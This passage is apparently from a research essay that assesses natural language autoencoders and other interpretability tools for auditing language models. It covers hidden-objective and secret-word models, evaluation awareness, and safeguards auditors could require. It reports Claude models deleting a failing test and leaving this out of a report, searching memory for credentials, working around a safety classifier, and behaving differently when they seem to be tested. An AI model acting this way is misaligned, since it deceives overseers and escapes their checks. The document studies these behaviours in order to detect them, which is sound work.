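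Fraser-Taliente and colleagues have some counterevidence. When Claude Opus 4.6 was about to write the second line of a rhyming couplet about a carrot, the NLA mentioned a rabbit in its description of the activation at the line break. The researchers changed "rabbit" to "mouse" in the description, changed related words to match, and ran both versions through the reconstructor. They then added the difference between the two outputs to the model's activation. When they scaled the difference up enough, the model stopped ending the line with "rabbit", and "mouse" and "house" became the most common endings. The method worked only about half the time.

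Šekrst and Geld reply that the change in the model's behaviour, not the reconstruction score, confirmed the description here. That seems right. Their argument shows that a high FVE can't establish that NLAs are right about what a state does, but not that NLAs are usually wrong about it.

Denamganaï proves a similar result. Suppose the verbalizer swapped "agree" and "refuse" in its descriptions, and the reconstructor swapped them back before reconstructing the activations. Every reconstruction would stay the same, because (R ∘ σ⁻¹) ∘ (σ ∘ V) = R ∘ V, where V is the verbalizer, R the reconstructor and σ the swap. But a person reading the descriptions would draw the opposite conclusions. No reconstruction score can therefore guarantee that readers will learn the truth. In practice, high scores could still accompany accurate descriptions, since the warm start teaches the verbalizer to use words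 in their ordinary sense.

### Telling a true account from a close rival

Denamganaï then tested what readers can learn from the descriptions. For each of about 95 chatbot conversations, a language model wrote short true accounts of details such as the topic or the user's request. It then wrote up to eight altered versions of each account by changing one or two claims, such as replacing "reality-shifting" with "time-traveling". A judge model had to pick the true account from among the altered versions, using either the NLA's description of one activation or the conversation itself.

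The judge might do well without any evidence, because the rivals are all edits of the true account and may resemble one another. Denamganaï therefore also gave the judge evidence from the wrong conversation and used the result as a floor:

gain = (AUC − floor) / (1 − floor).

With a floor of 0.56 and an AUC of 0.615, the gain is about 12%, and a perfect judge would have a gain of 100%.

The judge's gain was 12% from the descriptions for Qwen2.5-7B and about 25% from those for Gemma 3 12B, compared with between 92% and 100% from the conversations. Other ways of turning the activation into text did no better. An Activation Oracle, a model trained to answer questions about activations, gave a gain of 19%, and a list of the words the activation makes most likely gave at most 7%.

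The descriptions worked much better when the alternatives were true accounts of other conversations. In that case, judges and other automated readers had gains of 58% to 74% for Qwen. This fits Šekrst and Geld's argument, since the descriptions were good evidence of which conversation had taken place but poor evidence of what had happened in it.

This seems to conflict with Lek and colleagues' finding that descriptions distinguish between similar texts. Text length may explain the difference, since one activation near the end of a long conversation can't be expected to preserve every detail. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also recommend looking for recurring themes across descriptions of many tokens, whereas Denamganaï used one description of one token.

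Anyone can find out what a conversation was about by reading it, without an NLA. Denamganaï's second experiment tested whether the descriptions reveal something about the model itself, namely whether a hint in the prompt caused its answer to a multiple-choice question. This can't be determined from the conversation, but it can be checked by running the model again without the hint. For both models, a simple linear classifier could detect the hint's influence in the activation. The descriptions never mentioned the hint, and judges who read them recovered little of this information.

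Bazzani and Mossing ran a similar test on Qwen3-8B. They showed it 30 questions with a black square beside the correct option, followed by one with the square beside a wrong option. A judge had to tell from the NLA's description whether the square had caused the model's mistake. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had used the same kind of prompt, but they asked whether the squares marked correct answers, which is a fact about the text. Neither longer training nor a better design helped much in Bazzani and Mossing's version, and they suggest that activations may contain little information about what the model would have done otherwise. Denamganaï found such information with a classifier, though in other models and with a different kind of hint, so at least some of the loss seems to happen in the verbalizer.

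### Information that a reader of the text lacks

The best case for NLAs comes from tests that a copy of the text wouldn't pass. Bazzani and Mossing asked Qwen3-8B to judge the age group of a blog's author, the period in which a book was written, and the native language of someone writing in English. They removed texts that gave the answer away, then gave Qwen either the text or the NLA's descriptions of a few activations from it, using 32 wordings of the question. With almost every wording, Qwen was more accurate when it was given the descriptions. Li and colleagues found the opposite on the older benchmark, where the text alone was enough.

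However, the information was still in the text, since Claude Opus 4.8 was much more accurate than Qwen when it read the same texts without descriptions. Whether a description is vacuous therefore depends partly on who reads it. An NLA might help people notice things they would have missed in a text, but an overseer with access to a stronger model could ask that model instead.

Some facts about a model aren't in the text. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues studied a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku that researchers had trained to exploit supposed biases in the reward model, the system that scores answers during training, and to hide this. It had learned about these biases from invented documents about an Oxford study. The NLA's descriptions mentioned reward-model biases, and sometimes the Oxford study, even for generic prompts, although the NLA's own training texts contained none of those documents.

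But Li and colleagues' objection applies here, because this verbalizer started as a copy of the model with the hidden objective. Its descriptions could have drawn on what that model had already learned about the Oxford study. NLAs trained on a later layer often mentioned particular biases but didn't mention the reward model, which suggests that the activations mattered too. If the descriptions had come only from the verbalizer's earlier training, the choice of layer should have made less difference.

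Bazzani and Mossing's tests with secret words largely avoid this problem. Other researchers had trained 20 versions of Qwen3-8B to keep a secret word, such as "ship" or "moon". The NLA came from the original Qwen3-8B, which had never been trained on the secrets. It read an activation from the start of the target model's reply, before any of the reply could reveal the word. Its descriptions still revealed some of the words. In a related test, the researchers added a concept to the activations while the model read an unrelated text, and checked whether the descriptions mentioned it. These tests are the clearest evidence that NLAs can report something specific to the target model, because neither the text nor the verbalizer's own knowledge could have supplied the answer.

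In a third test, Bazzani and Mossing looked for signs that a model knew it was making something up. They had Qwen look up facts with a broken tool and kept the cases where it invented an answer without admitting it. Some descriptions of the invented passages included phrases like "mock license records". Only about 1% of descriptions suggested fabrication when there was none. But the results varied so much between training runs that they didn't use this test to compare NLAs.

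Longer training had mixed effects on these abilities. Across 12 training runs, every score improved sharply in the first 100 steps. Over the next 400, the NLAs kept getting better at revealing secret words and added concepts for most of that period. Their scores for judging an author's age and detecting the influence of a hint barely changed. They got worse at identifying a book's period and at naming the method behind the model's answer to a maths problem, even though reconstruction continued to improve. Bazzani and Mossing suggest that the verbalizer may have been replacing information that matters to an auditor with information that helps the reconstructor more. Their extreme case is a verbalizer that repeats the text verbatim.

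## What auditors of frontier models could require

Anthropic's system cards report how it trained and tested its Claude models. Recent cards cite interpretability results as evidence of what a model knew or noticed when it misbehaved. Before relying on such a result, an auditor has to make sure that the explanation behind it doesn't just restate the transcript and wouldn't fit another model equally well.

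### Interpretability in system cards

In its alignment assessment of Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic experimented with SAE features, attribution graphs (estimates of how much each feature contributed to an output) and activation oracles, which it has since renamed activation verbalizers.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview describes monitoring on a larger scale. During training, Anthropic tracked SAE features for concepts such as deception, distress and reward hacking (exploiting flaws in how a task is graded). It flagged a transcript if a feature's strongest activation was in the top 1% of a comparison set. It then discarded groups of transcripts in which the model was only reading about the concept or writing fiction about it, and researchers reviewed the most worrying of the rest. Because this threshold flags about 1% of ordinary transcripts for every feature, a flag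 is weak evidence until someone has read the transcript.

In one flagged episode, the task involved deleting files, but a bug had left the model without a deletion tool, so it emptied the files instead. A feature labelled "guilt and shame over moral wrongdoing" was active while the model considered this workaround, and Anthropic inferred that the model represented it as morally wrong. That inference depends on the label being accurate. If the feature also responds to awkward compromises, the episode is much less worrying.

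Auditors also can't tell what a feature does from its label. When Mythos Preview searched a computer's memory for credentials it lacked, a feature for unsafe and risky code was active. Amplifying that feature strongly suppressed the search, though one might expect the opposite from its label.

When Anthropic interprets a verbalizer's descriptions, it regards a concept that keeps recurring, especially at several positions, as "solid evidence" that the activations represent it. Checking for repetition helps to catch random inventions, but it is less useful for catching descriptions that merely restate the transcript, because all the positions come from that same transcript.

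Mythos Preview once deleted a test file that its own code change had broken, and left this out of its final report. It never wrote about grading, but the verbalizer's descriptions mentioned a grader at about 10% of the tokens. Anthropic found no SAE features for grader awareness, and was inclined to trust the verbalizer and attribute the mismatch to the SAE. However, the system prompt stated that most of the reward came from making failing tests pass, so the text already covered grading in general. Some descriptions were more specific, such as one about worry over being "penalized for deleting tests". Anthropic did not test whether any of this affected the model's behaviour.

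In the June 2026 card for Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic writes that its interpretability analyses indicate that the model is aware that some of its reckless actions are transgressive. Active features alone cannot support that claim. Anthropic was more careful in the Mythos Preview card, where it concluded that features for secrecy and policy violations tracked the model's attempt to get around a safety classifier, but did not show that the model thought the attempt was wrong.

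### Finding a hidden motive

Tests with a known answer give a better idea of how much these tools help. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues adapted one from *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (Marks and colleagues, 2025). The audited model was the version of Claude 3.5 Haiku that secretly exploits supposed biases in its reward model. It was trained on invented documents that listed 52 biases, such as a liking for chocolate in recipes, and further training taught it to act on 47 of them.

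An auditing agent running on Claude Sonnet 4.6 could talk to the target and, depending on the condition, could also use an NLA, an SAE or a search of the training data. To win, it had to show in its report that the target knew about these biases as a documented phenomenon, not just that the target had the chocolate bias.

According to Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), agents with NLAs won 12% to 15% of the time without access to the training data, compared with less than 3% for agents without NLAs, even with other interpretability tools. In a typical win, the agent got the target to put chocolate in a recipe, read the NLA descriptions of the target's reply, and found phrases like "known reward model biases".

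Agents that could search only the pretraining data often looked for "reward model" and found the invented documents almost immediately, so NLAs didn't help them. Agents with all the training data did worse because they mostly searched data from the later stages, and NLAs did help them. NLAs didn't significantly increase the number of odd habits that agents found.

The comparison with agents that lacked NLAs makes this much better evidence than a case study. But the grading rubric may favour NLAs somewhat. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues added a clause that gives credit for evidence from the target's internals, which an NLA supplies in ready-made sentences. They checked the rubric against 22 reports they had graded by hand, then froze it. The verbalizer is a copy of the target, so it may also have already contained information about the documents.

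A success rate of 12% to 15% also makes a clean result weak evidence of safety. Suppose one model in ten has a hidden motive, and an audit finds it 13% of the time with no false alarms. A clean audit then lowers the chance of a hidden motive only from 10% to 0.1 × 0.87 / (0.1 × 0.87 + 0.9), or 8.8%.

*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) compared more tools on 56 models, each trained to have one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattery or a secret political loyalty. The auditing agent had ten guesses per investigation and succeeded 35.5% of the time with only ordinary chat. The best tool raised this to 58.0% without reading the model's internals. It used a second language model to write many different opening texts for the target to continue.

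Tools that read or changed activations raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on models where the researchers had implanted the behaviour through documents and used the weaker of two methods to train against confessing. They made little difference on models trained on example conversations. SAEs helped little on any type of model, and steering towards honesty cut the overall rate to 22.3%.

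Sheshadri and colleagues also found that a tool could do well in standalone tests without improving the agent's audits. Sometimes the agent hardly used the tool, and sometimes it couldn't separate the useful output from the noise or turn that output into a hypothesis.

### Predicting the effect of an edited prompt

Implanted behaviours may be unusually easy for interpretability tools to find. In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) tested the tools on behaviours that nobody had implanted. Their system, CHIVE, searches ordinary conversations for unexpected behaviour, then edits the prompt to find out what caused it.

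In one case, Gemma 3 27B had to explain code containing a function randomNum(max, min). It misstated the function's output range in 26 of 30 responses. After the investigator renamed the parameters "a" and "b", the model made that mistake in only one of 30.

Karvonen and colleagues turned such experiments into claims that a particular edit would change how often a behaviour occurs by at least 30 percentage points. They labelled a claim true if the measured change was at least 50 points and false if it was at most 15, and dropped the rest. A language model, the predictor, read the transcript and estimated the probability that the claim was true. Some predictors could also consult an activation oracle, an NLA or an SAE up to five times. The table gives the AUC on 1,294 claims about Gemma.

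| Predictor | Transcript only | With activation oracle | With NLA | With SAE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 0.819 | 0.810 | 0.812 | 0.809 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.793 | 0.784 | 0.654 | 0.746 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.814 | 0.810 | 0.808 | 0.812 |

Gemini did no better with any of the tools than with the transcript alone, and two of them made it clearly worse. More tool calls didn't help, nor did reading more tokens or having a stronger model optimise the prompts overnight.

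The NLA descriptions that the predictor read usually mentioned both the edited feature and the behaviour, but they stated the causal link between them for only three of 479 true claims. Vaguer clues appeared for 47% of true claims and 30% of false ones, so they contained some information. But adding them to the transcript-only prediction raised its AUC by just 0.001, which suggests that the transcript already contained nearly all of that information.

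Sometimes the descriptions misled the predictor. A user asked what goals streamers set on the video site Twitch, without naming a channel, and Gemma looked up "xqc", a channel name it had copied from the default setting of an unrelated tool. The NLA's descriptions were about famous streamers, and xqc is one, so the predictor wrongly predicted that changing the default would make no difference.

CHIVE is a demanding test for these tools because the causes it covers are in the prompt, where a transcript reader can find them. An implanted secret is easier to spot because it shows up in the activations as a concept missing from the text. Karvonen and colleagues also excluded tools that change activations, because using them would come close to running the experiment itself. Their result doesn't show that the tools fail when the cause is hidden, but an auditor can't check the tools in those cases,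 and their failure in cases that can be checked is a bad sign.

Supporters of NLAs often recommend them for generating hypotheses, which other methods then test. Karvonen and colleagues examined this use by describing the behaviour in four of Fraser-Taliente and colleagues' case studies and asking two older Claude models to guess the cause. In one case, an early version of Opus 4.6 answered English prompts in Russian because of faulty training data. For every case, each model included the NLA's suggested cause among its first three guesses in at least six of ten attempts. Karvonen and colleagues knew the causes when they wrote the descriptions, which may have made guessing easier. Even so, an auditor could reasonably ask for a list of such guesses before crediting a tool with a discovery.

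### Eight safeguards

The table lists eight safeguards, the failure each would catch, and the resources each requires. "Established" means published benchmarks or audits already use the safeguard. "Proposed" means researchers recommend it or have tried it in individual studies. "Inferred" means it follows from the failures of explanation metrics but has no established example in audits.

| Safeguard | Failure it would catch | Main cost | Status |
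|---|---|---|---|
| Score a null explanation | The metric rewards empty explanations | Someone has to devise a convincing null | Proposed |
| Compare with a reader who has only the transcript | The explanation restates the text | It gives no credit to a tool that only saves reading time | Established in research |
| Repeat on a randomised or unrelated model | The explanation would fit any model | It needs a second model, and sometimes a second tool | Proposed |
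| Use near-miss alternatives | The gist is right but the key detail is wrong | The result depends on how good the alternatives are | Proposed |
| Fix the length | An explanation scores well by mentioning more | It cuts short explanations that need the space | Established for highlighted words, inferred for audits |
| State in advance what would refute the claim | Any result can count as support | Surprising findings need a fresh test | Proposed for research, inferred for audits |
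| Test by intervention | A correlation passes for a cause | It needs access to the model's internals, and may push the model into unnatural states | Established at Anthropic |
| Withhold the metric from those who tune the method | Tuning raises the score without improving the explanation | Development is slower, and hidden tests can leak | Inferred |

Torrielli, Barmina and colleagues (2026), in *Selecting the Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders*, used several of these. They gave the same prompts to models trained to hide a secret word ("moon", "ship" or "snow"). None of the prompts contained these words. The NLA descriptions named a model's own secret word at 12% to 25% of positions and another model's at no more than 2.8%. Because every model received the same prompts, restating them can't explain the difference.

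They also chose their main measure for two datasets before running the full experiment, and checked their procedure against random scores and shuffled labels. Another of their datasets contains attempts to trick a model into giving up an access code, and a judge had to decide whether each description was about the threat. The question was so broad that a description of a model calmly guarding its code also qualified, and the judge answered yes at 68% to 86% of positions. A null explanation taken from a conversation without an attack would have exposed the problem.

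An auditor who also has the model from before its extra training can subtract what the two versions share. In *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026) ran the same text through both versions of a model and had the verbalizer describe the difference between their activations. This recovered the secret word for most of the models they tested. On the harder task of detecting a model that had become broadly misaligned, the approach beat a method without access to the internals but did not beat the best existing methods.

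*AuditBench* partly implements the last safeguard. Sheshadri and colleagues developed their tools on 12 of the 56 models, so the other 44 had no part in the tuning. A stricter version would have someone else choose the test models and keep them secret.

The first two safeguards take few enough resources that auditors could require them in every audit. Interventions and second models require access that an outside auditor may not have, so the developer might have to run those tests to the auditor's specification.

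The eight safeguards come from research papers and system cards, and are not requirements of the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, government AI institutes or third-party audit standards. An auditor working under any of these needs to check separately what it requires of interpretability evidence. System cards receive some outside scrutiny. Simula's *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5* compares that card with earlier ones from Anthropic and with cards from OpenAI and Google to assess how transparent and verifiable they are.

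### "The model believes it is being tested"

This claim matters because a model that recognises a test may behave better in it than in real use. Nobody can observe the belief directly. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore made three changes that should strengthen or weaken it in Opus 4.6, and checked whether the NLA's descriptions changed to match:

- **Tests against real use.** They compared 16 evaluations with ordinary conversations and coding sessions.
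- **Steering.** They added or subtracted a vector for being tested. It was the difference between the model's activations on a prompt stating that it was undergoing testing and on a matched prompt without that statement.
- **Realism.** They had Claude rewrite the prompts of 11 evaluations. A multiple-choice chemistry question, for example, became a message from someone who had just made the compound in a lab.

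For each transcript, they took the descriptions of 50 random tokens from the model's responses and counted the transcript as aware if a grader found awareness in any of those descriptions. The measure moved as predicted each time, although several of the differences for realism were within the noise. The share of transcripts counted as aware was 26% for problems in the coding benchmark SWE-bench Verified and under 1% for real conversations on Claude.ai. It exceeded 5% on ten of the 16 evaluations, and on seven of those ten the model never wrote that it suspected a test.

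However, a state that only tracks how artificial a prompt looks would respond in much the same way. Tests look more artificial than real conversations, and the rewriting makes them look less so. Steering doesn't rule this out, because adding a vector made from prompts about testing may simply put that concept into the activations for the verbalizer to report. But the measure was also low on real conversations that Anthropic had flagged for harmful content or attempts to bypass safeguards. Many of those presumably look artificial too, which is some evidence that the state tracks more than artificiality.

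But the grader's examples support the objection. It counted "Thinking through a complex GPQA-style question" as awareness, but not "Indian chemistry exam format". Both phrases describe a kind of text, and a reader who knew GPQA, a well-known science benchmark, could have written the first without seeing any activations.

An auditor could give the grader null explanations, which name only the kind of text. If the grader counts these as awareness, the measure doesn't separate recognising a format from believing anything about the situation. A language model could also serve as a transcript-only reader, writing its own descriptions from the text up to each of the 50 tokens, without the activations. The NLA's rate would be evidence from inside the model only to the extent that it exceeds this reader's rate. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues suggest that asking the model afterwards might also work,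 but they prefer NLAs because a question lets the model draw new conclusions and relies on its honesty.

Auditors could require every condition to have the same number of descriptions, since comparisons are unfair otherwise. If a transcript counts as aware when any of 50 descriptions qualifies, small grader errors add up. A grader that wrongly accepts one description in a thousand will flag 5% of transcripts, assuming its errors are independent. At one in a hundred, it will flag 39%. The unit of counting also matters. In the automated audits reported in the Mythos Preview system card, 7.6% of the model's turns showed awareness of some kind. Unverbalized awareness appeared somewhere in 28.7% of separate conversations and in a majority of full investigations, although some investigations ended by discussing the evaluation openly.

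The measure flagged two of 50 real coding sessions, and both were conversations about designing evaluations. A grader should therefore have to choose between "the model is being tested" and similar explanations, such as "the text is about tests" or "the user is trying to manipulate the model". In a test of whether Opus 4.6 would resort to blackmail, one description was "this feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me", which fits the manipulation explanation about as well as the testing one.

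Auditors could require an experiment that could refute the claim that a measure tracks a model's belief that it is being tested, and not just how artificial the prompt looks. In one prompt, a teacher would paste in a benchmark question and explain that she is checking it for her class. In a second, a natural-looking customer message would follow a system prompt stating that the session is a test of the model. A control would say instead that the session is a test of the customer's software, to rule out a response to the word "test" alone. If the measure tracks belief, adding the teacher's explanation should lower it and the second prompt's system message should raise it, but the control's should not. If it tracks artificial looks, it should barely move. The auditor would write down beforehand how large a change counts.

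The blackmail test shows why this helps. The measure detected less awareness in that test than the model openly expressed. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues attribute the gap to the 50 random tokens missing the relevant passages. But descriptions of tokens right next to those passages didn't mention awareness either, so the measure can evidently miss a suspicion the model puts into words.

Auditors could run the same transcripts through an earlier version of the model, such as one not trained as an assistant, to see whether the descriptions depend on that training. If the descriptions stayed the same, the simplest explanation would be that both versions recognise the format of a test.

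In an early version of Mythos Preview, Anthropic subtracted vectors related to being tested. Misaligned behaviour rose moderately, mainly because the model cooperated more with misuse, while random vectors had smaller or no significant effects. So the test-related vectors capture something that affects behaviour. But when Anthropic used a similar vector to detect awareness of being tested, the results agreed only weakly with the verbalizer's. The causal evidence and the awareness rates may therefore concern different states.

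The steering results can also be read differently. The system card for Opus 4.6 suggests that the model may recognise misuse partly by considering whether it is being tested, in which case it would also consider this in real use. The blogger thezvi writes in *Claude Opus 4.6* that this shouldn't be difficult to test.

A more direct intervention would edit the descriptions themselves. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues did this in a toy case where a user asked for an odd number but the system prompt contained a formula that rewarded even ones. Opus 4.6 almost always gave an even number. They changed "rewarded" to "penalized" in the NLA's descriptions of one token and steered the model with the difference between the two versions, as they had with the rabbit couplet. The model then gave odd numbers more often than when it was steered with a random vector. The original behaviour was fragile, and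 they couldn't reproduce it through Anthropic's public interface. Auditors could use the same method to replace "safety evaluation" with "real customer" and see whether the model's behaviour changes.

Anthropic writes that it never trained Mythos Preview directly on the activations of its monitoring features. An auditor could ask for a similar commitment not to train on awareness scores, and could ask that test writers not revise prompts to lower them. Rewriting prompts until the score falls may only remove the words that the verbalizer picks up.

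Fraser-Taliente and colleagues recommend using their measure only to compare evaluations or conditions. A rate of 26% doesn't mean that the model believes it is being tested 26% of the time. On the current evidence, a developer could fairly state in a system card that the model's activations distinguish many tests from real use, and that the model often doesn't mention this. To claim that the model believes it is being tested, the developer would need the experiment that separates belief from a reaction to prompts that look artificial.
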